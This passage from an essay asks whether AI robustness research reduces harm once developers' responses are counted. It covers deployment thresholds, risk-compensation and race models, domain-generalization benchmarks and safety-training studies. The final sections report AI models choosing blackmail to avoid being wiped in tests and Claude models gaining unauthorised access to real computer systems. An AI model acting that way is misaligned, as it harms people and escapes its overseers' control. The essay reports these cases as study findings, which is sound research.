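| Equal weights | 0.5 years | 98% | 210,000 |

With a fixed bar, the research causes 100,000 extra failures. With weights of 9 and 1 it prevents 40,000, so a pass-through of 25% is enough to reverse the result. The result also depends on how long failures are counted. If the count stops five years after the original launch date, the same weights give 260,000 failures with the research and 250,000 without it. The two totals are equal at six years. People who expect the next few years to be the dangerous ones have reason to count over a short period, which makes an early launch look worse.

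Use seldom stays constant, though, and its growth rate depends heavily on how it is measured. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that the number of tokens (fragments of text) that language models process has been growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. User numbers have grown far more slowly. ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and more than 1 billion active users a year later, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). That is growth of roughly 40%, if the two counts are comparable.

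Suppose an early launch moves the whole growth curve forward, so that use is ahead of where it would have been on every later date. If use grows by a factor of *g* a year and the launch comes *t* years earlier, total harm rises when

*g*^*t* > *f*₁ / *f*₂

With equal weights, the launch comes half a year earlier and the failure rate falls from 5% to 2%. If use grows 40% a year, it is 1.2 times what it would have been, and the number of failures falls by about half. If use grows tenfold a year, it is 3.2 times what it would have been, and failures rise by about a quarter. With weights of 9 and 1, failures rise by a third even at 40% growth.

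Token counts overstate the growth in uses, because a single agent working on a long task can process a huge number of tokens. User counts understate it, because each person's use can also grow. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. This suggests that use also spreads into new conditions, though it doesn't show that better reliability was the cause. Only growth caused by a robustness gain should count against that gain. Once nearly everyone who wants a product has it, having released it early no longer affects how many people use it.

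### A million operations

The same condition applies to rare disasters, where even one would be too many. Critch's 55% confidence in a million safe operations requires the chance of disaster per operation to be at most about 6 in 10 million. When failures are rare and independent, the chance of getting through *N* operations without a disaster is close to *e*^(−*Nf*), where *f* is the chance of disaster per operation and *Nf* is the expected number of disasters. If robustness research halves the failure rate and companies respond by running twice as many operations, *Nf* doesn't change, so the chance of a disaster stays the same.

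A million operations is not many for a widely used AI system. UNU puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at about 29,000 messages a second, or a million every 35 seconds. Hardly any of those messages could start a disaster, so this compares scale, not risk. But if every message could, 55% confidence of getting through a single day's 2.5 billion messages without a failure would require a failure rate below about one in 4 billion.

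Rates like that are hard to establish by testing. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 6 in 10 million, a tester needs about 5 million trials without a failure, all under the conditions of actual use.

Critch's figure is an average on a logarithmic scale, so the operations need not all be equally safe. A single operation with a 45% chance of disaster would use up the whole allowance for the million. Failures also may not be independent, because a million copies of one model share the same flaws. They may all be safe for years and then fail together when conditions change. For the same average failure rate, this correlation makes a period without any disaster more likely but makes any disaster that does happen bigger.

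*On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vasiliuk, 2025) makes a related argument against judging systems by their average risk on unfamiliar data. The danger depends on how often unfamiliar inputs arrive and how many inputs the system handles, so Vasiliuk proposes using the expected worst case within a given number of inputs. On popular image benchmarks, however, errors on familiar data often made up most of the total risk. In those cases, better robustness to unfamiliar data can remove only a small part of the failures.

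### What someone would have to measure

To estimate the pass-through for a real product, a researcher would need the yearly growth of each quality and the rate at which the developer trades one for another, such as how much more the developer would pay for one more point of reliability. If the developer uses separate minimums, the researcher would need to know which one the system will meet last. Estimating total harm also requires the failure rate in each kind of condition, the mix of conditions before and after the gain, the growth in use that the gain causes, and the average harm per failure.

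The gain is hard to measure because developers see only test results. Suppose a method adds 4 points to a system's test score but only 1 point in actual use. A developer who trusts the test brings the launch forward as if all 4 points were real. With equal weights, the developer launches half a year early and gives up 1 point of ordinary progress, which cancels the real gain. With weights of 9 and 1, the developer gives up 3 points, so users get a system 2 points less reliable than without the research. With a fixed bar, the system is 3 points less reliable.

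Users lose reliability whenever the fraction of the measured gain that is real is smaller than one minus the pass-through. For users to break even, a quarter of the measured gain has to be real with equal weights, and all of it with a fixed bar. So if Critch is right about how developers decide, robustness methods that do better on benchmarks than in practice make deployed systems worse, which is a stronger criticism of the field than the one he made.

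Better test scores may not mean that a system is more reliable. CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* lists five things to measure, including performance on slightly unfamiliar data and the ability to recognise very unfamiliar data. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, argues that nobody can be certain that a deep neural network will work well within its known bounds, or that it will work badly outside them.

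The model also freezes a system on the day it launches, whereas AI companies update theirs. Suppose the developer has a fixed bar of 95% and keeps improving the system by 2 points a year after launch. Failures stop after two and a half years, by which time a million uses a year have produced 62,500 of them. A robustness gain of 4 points starts the same sequence two years earlier and leaves the total at 62,500. The extra 100,000 failures in the table came entirely from assuming that nobody would fix the system. (Real systems don't improve in a straight line to perfection, so the exact equality is an artefact, but updates do shrink the harm from an early launch.)

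The ability to update a system after release may also lower the threshold for deploying it. *Sell First, Fix Later* models a software company that can repair every copy of its product for one fixed cost, and finds that this gives the company a reason to release a buggier product early and patch it once the market has grown. *Patching the Cloud* extends this to software that runs on the seller's own computers, as most chatbots do. Such a seller bears more of the cost of defects, yet it profits most by releasing even earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller share of them. In the first model, however, a monopolist still releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society.

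Finally, the model has only one developer, whose threshold doesn't depend on anyone else. A developer with rivals may lower its threshold to launch before them or raise it to win their customers. A robustness method that every developer can use may change what they all do.

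## Economic models of how safety gains are spent

In the threshold model, the developer's standard was given in advance. Economists instead let developers choose how safe and how capable to make a system, and ask how that choice changes when safety becomes cheaper. In these models, developers usually give up part of a safety gain to get more capability. This is a form of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer.

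### A single developer

The model in *Notes on risk compensation* has one AI lab, whose system either causes a catastrophe or turns out to be safe. Outside researchers have done an amount *S* of safety work, and the lab then picks a level of capability *C*. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is *e*^(−*C*/*S*), so doubling the safety work lets the lab double capability at the same risk. A catastrophe is worth nothing to the lab. A safe system is worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without the system. The lab therefore maximises

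*e*^(−*C*/*S*) · (*C* + *k*)

and its best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* is smaller than *k*. If *k* is zero, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1/*e*, or 37%, however much safety work anyone does. If *k* is positive, which the author thinks is the more typical case, more safety work makes catastrophe more likely. The table takes *k* = 1 and also shows what happens if capability cannot go above 3.

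| Safety work | Capability, no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Capability, limit of 3 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

If people can gain only so much from riskier behavior, safety work first raises the risk and then lowers it. Aviation is one suggested example. Nobody would fly if planes crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety work made crashes possible by making flying popular. Later work reduced crashes per flight because passengers would gain little from using the added safety to fly more recklessly.

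The result therefore depends on how much safety worries hold developers back. One commenter thought these worries hardly held them back at all, in which case safety work reduces risk without being offset. The author largely agreed that this was true at the time but expected it to change. Neither had a measurement of risk compensation in AI, and the author asked readers for one.

The author also advises researchers to look for work that greatly improves the safety of the system a lab was going to deploy anyway, but not that of a more capable system it was holding back.

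### Competition and the safety tax

Competition gives a developer another reason to trade a safety gain for performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and co-authors in which every company learns of the same safety breakthrough. Each company could build the system it had planned at lower risk, but each also wants to outperform the others, and this competition can cancel the whole safety gain.

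The safety gain remains if companies have already reached a level of performance that is too expensive to exceed. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to have reached that level, so in this model safety research helps most when developers are careless. Total risk rises only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and the contest follows a particular formula, which Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice.

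Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give a version with explicit production functions. Each developer buys computing power, or compute, and splits it between performance and safety. If *y* is the compute spent on performance and *x* the compute spent on safety, then

*p* = *B* · *y*^*β*

*s* = *A* · *x*^*α* · *p*^(−*θ*)

Here *p* is performance and *s* is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 4 means a 4 in 5 chance of safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive each kind of spending is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly results grow with compute. The parameter *θ* sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A high *θ* means a large "safety tax", the cost of making a system safe. In an example from Jensen and colleagues, letting a self-driving car operate on city streets as well as motorways makes it more useful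 but makes the same level of safety more expensive. A developer's chance of winning the contest is its share of total performance, and if there is a disaster, no one gets the prize.

If compute gets cheaper and a developer doubles both kinds of spending, safety is multiplied by 2^(*α* − *θβ*), which is less than 1 when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Jensen and colleagues found that the same threshold applies in equilibrium, where each developer has made its best choice given the others' choices. For identical developers, cheaper compute makes disaster more likely if *θ* is above *α*/*β* and less likely if it is below. They checked this by solving the model for many sets of parameter values but did not prove it.

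They varied the price of compute, but a robustness method fits their equations as a rise in *A*. Take two identical developers with *α* = *β* = 0.5 and *θ* = 1, who lose only the prize in a disaster. Working through their best choices gives

*s*²(*s* − 1) = 2(*A*/*B*)²

If *A*/*B* is 10, each developer's odds of safety are 6.2 to 1, and the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 26%. Doubling *A* lowers that chance to 18%. It would fall to 14% if the developers kept their spending the same, but they cut safety's share of their compute from 28% to 19%. About two-thirds of the reduction in risk remains, even though both developers are racing for a single prize.

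That fraction depends on the chosen numbers, and Jensen and colleagues don't estimate *θ*. They note that there is far less research on how safety grows with compute than on how performance does. Developers also may not weigh costs and benefits this neatly. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* questions the assumption that they choose safety measures by how much safety each one provides relative to its cost.

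### Safety relative to general ability

Only the ratio *A*/*B* matters in the equation above, so research that doubles the productivity of both safety and performance spending leaves the chance of disaster unchanged.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose a similar rule in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They warn that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and say that researchers should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. Safety research can increase general AI ability as a side effect, which is called a capabilities externality. In the safety-tax model, the ratio *A*/*B*^*θ* has to rise, so the rule gets stricter as the safety tax grows. If *θ* is 2, a method that makes performance spending 10% more productive has to make safety spending 21% more productive just to keep the ratio constant.

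Hendrycks and Mazeika describe risk as a combination of a hazard, exposure to it and vulnerability to it. Robustness research reduces vulnerability by helping systems withstand attackers and unusual situations. They say a robustness method should lower risk, by reducing vulnerability, more than the accompanying gain in ability raises it. A bigger model that does better on data from unfamiliar hospitals because it does better at everything may not meet this standard. A detector that flags unfamiliar slides without changing the classifier is more likely to meet it. Laboratory tests are needed to determine whether robustness usually improves separately from general ability.

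They also think that making safety features cheaper encourages designers to include more of them, which counteracts risk compensation. They reject the idea that any level of reliability is sufficient when human extinction is at stake, because each tenfold cut in the failure rate makes civilisation last ten times longer on average. But this argument is about what developers should do, so it doesn't address Critch's concern about what they will do. Even a method with no capabilities externality can bring deployment forward if poor reliability was delaying it.

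### Does safety research speed up a race?

Race models go back at least to a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. In that model, each developer chooses a level of safety once. Choosing a lower level improves its chance of winning, which pushes the others to lower theirs. In newer models, developers can also change speed.

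*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI. It was written after the head of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down and let safety research catch up. In the model, the highest safe level of capability, called the safety threshold, rises at a steady rate whatever the firms do. While the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race at full speed or stay level with the threshold, which carries no risk.

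In the simplest case, where the risk above the threshold is constant, pacing is more profitable for both firms when

yearly risk of disaster > (1 − *g*) × growth in profits from racing

where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If racing raises profits by 10% a year and *g* is 0.5, pacing pays better once the risk exceeds 5% a year. If *g* is 0.9, a risk of 1% is enough. Faster safety progress therefore makes restraint easier to sustain. It never rules out a race, because however fast safety advances, there are levels of risk at which each firm will race if the other does.

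A lower risk above the threshold has the opposite effect. Suppose *g* is 0.5 and robustness research cuts the yearly risk from 6% to 4%. Racing becomes more attractive, so two firms that had been pacing themselves at no risk could start running a risk of 4% a year. The same research could have made restraint more attractive if it had raised the threshold faster. Robustness methods could plausibly do either, and the model includes no data on which is more common. It also assumes that each firm can see the other's progress. If firms can hide their progress for a while, pacing is harder to sustain.

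Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the size of the disaster doesn't affect when firms deploy. A firm that waits will suffer the same disaster if its rival deploys and fails, so the harm cancels out of its decision. On that view, research that makes a disaster less harmful is a clear gain, because it doesn't lead firms to deploy sooner. The result holds only if the winner takes almost the entire prize and the rival will deploy anyway. Tan cites another 2025 model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which firms decide before the race begins whether to cooperate. In that model, a severe enough disaster does make restraint stable.

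*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three labs, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. Requiring every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, without slowing the race, lowers the chance to 53.6%. Safety research therefore helps a good deal even in a race, but much less than slowing down, because each lab still gains from finishing first.

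Slowing down helps in this model only because safety knowledge keeps growing in the meantime. Otherwise, extra months would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems. A year of research at the original rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. This is relevant to the dispute between Critch and Christiano, because losing a month to faster deployment does more harm when researchers would have learned a lot in that month.

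Gan didn't estimate these inputs from data. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that labs spend half their compute on capability research and set how strongly they respond to the prize to match that share.

Whether safety research slows a lab down also depends on what the lab gives up to do it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking the compute from customers, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, with taking it from capability research, which delays them. There is some data on one of the model's inputs, the share of compute used for research. According to a leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. In the model, a research share above 64% makes capability research the cheaper source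 of safety compute, even if customers could later use everything it frees.

### A safety rule that lowers safety

Shah replied to Critch that better methods let regulators demand more. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak demand on the wrong company can lower safety. In its model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system, a specialist adapts it, for example to read tissue slides, and the two share the revenue. In the simplest version, customers pay only for safety, so revenue equals the final safety level. The developer's cost is the square of the safety level it reaches, and the specialist's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

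With revenue split equally and no regulation, each company contributes 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.50. Each gets 0.25 in revenue and pays 0.0625 in costs, for a profit of 0.1875. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the specialist can contribute the full 0.49 itself and still make a profit of 0.245 − 0.49² = 0.0049. The developer can then collect 0.245 at no cost, which is more than 0.1875, so it stops investing in safety and the final level falls to 0.49.

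Laufer and colleagues let the two companies renegotiate the revenue split once they know the rule. The developer then gets about 88% of the revenue and does half of the work, the specialist makes no profit, and safety is again 0.49, slightly below 0.50. Weaker rules can lower safety more. With a fixed equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that minimum, so safety can fall by almost a quarter.

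A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire, and regulating both companies can help them as well as the public. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Neither would invest that much without the rule, because neither could trust the other to do its part.

Robustness research can also remove the problem. If it halves the specialist's costs, the specialist adds 0.5 instead of 0.25, and safety reaches 0.75 under an equal split. The minimum of 0.49 then has no effect, because the specialist would exceed it even if the developer did nothing.

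The backfiring depends on the developer moving first and being able to count on the specialist to comply. The benefit from research depends on customers noticing safety and paying for it. Laufer and colleagues chose their numbers to illustrate the effect and did not fit them to real companies.

### The climb to Armageddon

In the models described so far, safety research does harm only when companies respond to it badly. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) present an argument that it can do harm even without such a response. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk lets her climb higher, so she falls further and ends up worse off than if she had been refused it.

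Cappelen and colleagues present an argument about AI with four premises. First, a safety failure is certain to happen. Second, the more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result. Third, safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. Fourth, people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. The argument concludes that people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues offer it as a puzzle, since it appears sound but its conclusion is very implausible, and they find it hard to refute.

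They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so a misread tissue slide doesn't count. They also exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't make the instruments more dangerous later.

The argument depends largely on failure being certain. Suppose disasters happen at a rate of 10% a year, and the harm a disaster would do grows by one unit a year. If AI development goes on forever, the first disaster comes after ten years on average and does an average of 10 units of harm. Halving the rate doubles both figures, as the argument predicts. But if the danger lasts only ten years, halving the rate cuts the chance of a disaster from 63% to 39%, and the expected harm falls from 2.6 units to 1.8. Gan's race model has a limited dangerous period like this, which ends when the most advanced AI arrives.

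Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. One, which they call Optimism, is that safety can improve faster than danger grows, so failure isn't certain. They answer that safety measures always depend on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety takes precision while destruction doesn't. They also argue that even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched, danger would eventually exceed safety through chance fluctuations. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can keep AI safe forever, but they don't show that a disaster is certain within any particular period.

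Mitigation means limiting the damage when a failure happens. They expect it to run into the same obstacles, and warn that it may also delay failures. But they concede that some measures are good at both preventing failures and limiting damage, like handles fixed to a cliff that make climbing easier and give a falling climber something to grab. They mention training against adversarial attacks as one such measure, so some robustness research may do both.

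The last reply, Holism, concerns what happens after the first failure. In one version, a serious failure teaches people how to prevent later ones. Cappelen and colleagues respond that if safety measures make one failure worse, they make every failure worse. That assumes people learn nothing from one failure to the next, which is the point in dispute. Learning also undermines the case for letting AI fail early. A small early failure is useful mainly because people respond with better safety measures, and by the original argument those measures would make the next failure worse.

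Another version accounts for later failures as well as the first. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving it means that the first successful attack will be larger, but it is still plainly right to save it. They accept this, but doubt that AI disasters are as inevitable or as independent of each other as these attacks.

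The argument is also weaker if harm has a maximum. They acknowledge in a footnote that it would then apply only until AI is powerful enough to cause that maximum, though they doubt that AI has such a limit. If harm in the earlier example stops growing at 5 units, halving the disaster rate raises the expected harm of the first disaster only from 3.9 units to 4.4, even if the danger never ends. It also delays that disaster by an average of ten years.

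## Laboratory tests of robustness methods

Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard is a net reduction in risk after counting any gain in general ability. Robustness research can meet it only if robustness can improve separately from general ability. Otherwise, progress in robustness is hard to distinguish from the general progress that leads companies to deploy AI sooner. Laboratory tests can help because experimenters can measure both robustness and general ability on the same model.

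### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

In a typical test, researchers train a network on data from several sources, such as hospitals, and then measure its accuracy on a source left out of training. They call this problem domain generalization. By 2020 the field had many specialised training methods, but their inventors had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and different rules for choosing the final model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms using the same tests on seven datasets. Ordinary training, when done carefully, reached state-of-the-art accuracy on all seven.

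The rule for choosing the final model matters because researchers usually train many versions of a network. If they keep the version that does best on the data source meant to be unseen, they have used that source to make the choice, so it is no longer unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose the final model.

Ordinary training does well partly because accuracy on shifted data tends to rise with accuracy on familiar data. *Accuracy on the Line* documents this across many networks and datasets. If each network is a point on a graph, with its familiar accuracy on one axis and its shifted accuracy on the other, the points often lie close to the line

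Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = *m* · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + *c*

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. The slope *m* and the intercept *c* differ from one pair of datasets to the next.

*Effective robustness* is how far a network's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what this line predicts. With invented values of 1 for *m* and −0.8 for *c*, the line predicts 68% on shifted data for a network that scores 90% on familiar data, and 80% for one that scores 95%. Suppose a new method takes a network from 90% to 95% on familiar data and from 68% to 84% on shifted data. The network's effective robustness is now 4 points, the difference between 84% and the predicted 80%. The line predicts the other 12 points of the gain for any method that raises accuracy on familiar data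 from 90% to 95%.

Taori and colleagues introduced the measure in 2020, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 image classifiers and found that most techniques gave no effective robustness to natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but fell far short of closing the gap. Companies also use such data to make models more capable in general, which makes this technique one of the hardest to separate from general progress.

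### Networks that leave the line

In 2022, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues checked the pattern on a much larger scale in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They took networks of nine designs, already trained on a large general image collection, and fine-tuned each network on a single dataset. They then tested it on other datasets with the same classes but different kinds of images, such as photographs instead of sketches. In all, they trained more than 31,000 networks and compared results on 172 pairs of familiar and shifted datasets.

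On some pairs of familiar and shifted datasets, networks' accuracy on the shifted data rose linearly with their accuracy on the familiar data. On others, networks with almost the same familiar accuracy had very different shifted accuracy, so familiar accuracy didn't help in choosing between them. On some pairs every network failed on the shifted data, and other pairs showed no clear pattern. Wenzel and colleagues found no pair where higher familiar accuracy went with systematically lower shifted accuracy, and they still recommended maximising familiar accuracy. When researchers had a second shifted dataset, accuracy on it was a better predictor of accuracy on the first than familiar accuracy was.

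They also found that accuracy on artificially corrupted images and accuracy under attack both correlated with accuracy on familiar data, but were almost unrelated to the part of performance specific to natural shifts. This supports Koh and colleagues' decision to test on natural shifts. No single method was best across all the shifts.

A year later, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues found the missing pattern in the tumour dataset from *WILDS*. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed used for training, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for between one and ten passes through the data. Among versions of the same network, those that did better at familiar hospitals tended to do worse at the new one. They also trained 24,000 more versions in groups, with a penalty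 when versions in a group relied on the same features, and the trend was much clearer in these.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the inverse pattern because they sampled too narrow a range of networks. To show how, they plotted only the ordinary versions with ten passes of retraining, with all ten starting networks on one graph, and the pattern disappeared. They also tested five more datasets and found inverse patterns on four. In one of these, a small language model sorts research paper abstracts into 172 subjects, and the test abstracts come from a different period than the training ones.

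Higher accuracy on familiar data can go with lower accuracy on new data when a feature is helpful in the first and misleading in the second. Suppose a network that uses only cell shape is right 80% of the time at every hospital, while one that uses only the stain is right 90% of the time at the training hospitals and 40% at the new one. An engineer who wants the best result at the new hospital has to accept a worse one at the training hospitals. This kind of robustness has no capabilities externality on familiar data, because the system gets worse there, but it could still make the product usable at new hospitals.

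Most developers would not find the more robust network, because they choose among versions by accuracy on familiar data, as many benchmarks recommend. Teney and colleagues also describe earlier work by Andreassen and colleagues, in which pretrained networks early in fine-tuning were more accurate on unfamiliar data than their accuracy on familiar data predicted, but lost this advantage by the end. A developer who keeps fine-tuning until accuracy on familiar data peaks may therefore be removing the extra robustness.

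### Benchmarks that cannot detect the benefit

If the stain in the hospital example still predicted the label correctly 85% of the time at the new hospital, a network that ignored it would do worse at both hospitals, and there would be no case for robustness training. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks have the same problem. Researchers use them to test methods that stop a network from relying on unstable features, but in the test data those features don't change enough for ignoring them to improve accuracy.

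Salaudeen and colleagues work out the conditions under which a test can reveal that a network relies on unstable features. Under those conditions, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data should not have a strong positive correlation. Most of the leading benchmarks do show one, so if their argument is right, these benchmarks are unsuitable for measuring the benefit of special robustness methods. The methods' long record of failing to beat ordinary training would then be weaker evidence against them than it appears.

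A benchmark's results can depend heavily on which sources it includes. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports results on handwritten digits that experimenters coloured so that colour helps to predict the label. Colour was related to the label in the same way in two sources and in the opposite way in a third. Standard methods kept high accuracy on the first two sources and did badly on the reversed one. With the same methods, adding another source with the usual colours left the worst result far from the median, while adding one with reversed colours brought it much closer.

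The misspecification argument has a weakness as a guide to deployment, though, because a benchmark that tests a method poorly can still fairly represent the conditions a product will face. If unstable features mostly remain useful across the real hospitals, cameras and users in *WILDS*, deployers may not often encounter the severe shifts that the special methods are meant for.

Pretraining complicates all of these tests. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the standard definition of the problem requires an unseen test source but doesn't address pretrained weights. When a model has already learned from a large part of the internet, it is hard to be sure that any public dataset is new to it. A high score may mean only that the test data was not out of distribution for that model. Users of a product have no reason to mind this, but the score is then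 weak evidence of how the model will cope with something new.

### Safety scores and general ability in language models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked a similar question about language models in *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's results on standard ability tests into one capability score, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark followed that score across models. Many followed it closely. A company could present better results on those benchmarks as progress in safety when it had only built a more capable model, which is what the title means. Other benchmarks did not follow the capability score, and on a test of hazardous knowledge the more capable models scored as less safe.

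A high correlation among the models that companies have built so far doesn't prove that nobody can improve one score without the other. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to do so for ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a target model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the model's scores on safety benchmarks and tried again.

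The best methods reduced all ten failures and largely preserved general ability. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in simulated conversations with many turns, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the target. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers. If a model had started at 60%, the agents would have brought it to 94% and the humans to 68%. (The 28 humans had at most eight hours each.)

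This is better evidence than the image studies that safety can improve separately from ability, because the gains in those studies were small or came with more data. It applies to failures that researchers can already measure, since the agents need a benchmark to work against. Ability can also improve while other qualities lag. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' success rates rose faster than their reliability.

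### Does trained conduct hold in new situations?

A system has *robust competence* if it keeps its skill in unfamiliar conditions, and *robust conduct* if it keeps acting within the limits its developers intended. The tumour classifier lacked robust competence when it failed at a new hospital, while the ten failures are all failures of conduct. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin was still competent but used its skill for the wrong goal.

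In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied robust good behavior in language models. Their main tests place a model in a fictional dilemma where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In one version of the blackmail test, a model handling email learns that an employee is about to wipe it and that the same employee is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail. The researchers attribute this mainly to a gap in training, since most of the data then used to teach good behavior was ordinary chats without tools, while in the tests the model used tools and acted on its own.

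They then compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better. The table gives the average misconduct rate across the three kinds of dilemma.

| Added training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning as well | about 30 million | about 3% |
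| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The AI behaves well in every example in the first two sets of dilemmas, so the drop from 15% to 3% comes from how it explains its choices. To get those explanations, the researchers instructed the model that wrote the examples to think carefully about matters such as honesty and human oversight. They deleted this instruction before training, so the final model was trained only on the answers.

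In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. These conversations were much less like the tests than the largest set of dilemmas was, but they worked as well with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude normally rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

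A wider automated audit separated the two approaches. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misconduct, while training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misconduct in the audit. One released model had a similar history. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. (The two models differ in other ways too.)

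Training on copies of the test can easily improve test results more than real performance, which in the threshold model can leave users with a less reliable system. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for the related reason that it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

Other data that looked nothing like the tests also helped. Training on fictional stories of AIs behaving well and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations also helped a little, even though the tools were of no use for the tasks. Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that learned conduct can be narrow.

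The study covers a small number of scenarios and mostly small and mid-sized models from one company. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Seven months later, a less hopeful account came from the same company. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since some training in the May experiments carried over to new situations and some did not. Developers can't yet reliably tell in advance which training will carry over.

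### Failures that tests and detectors miss

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were in cybersecurity tests without their usual safeguards, and a misconfigured environment gave them internet access. In another test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic blames weak operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models already had the skill to break into the systems, so making their skills more robust would not have helped.

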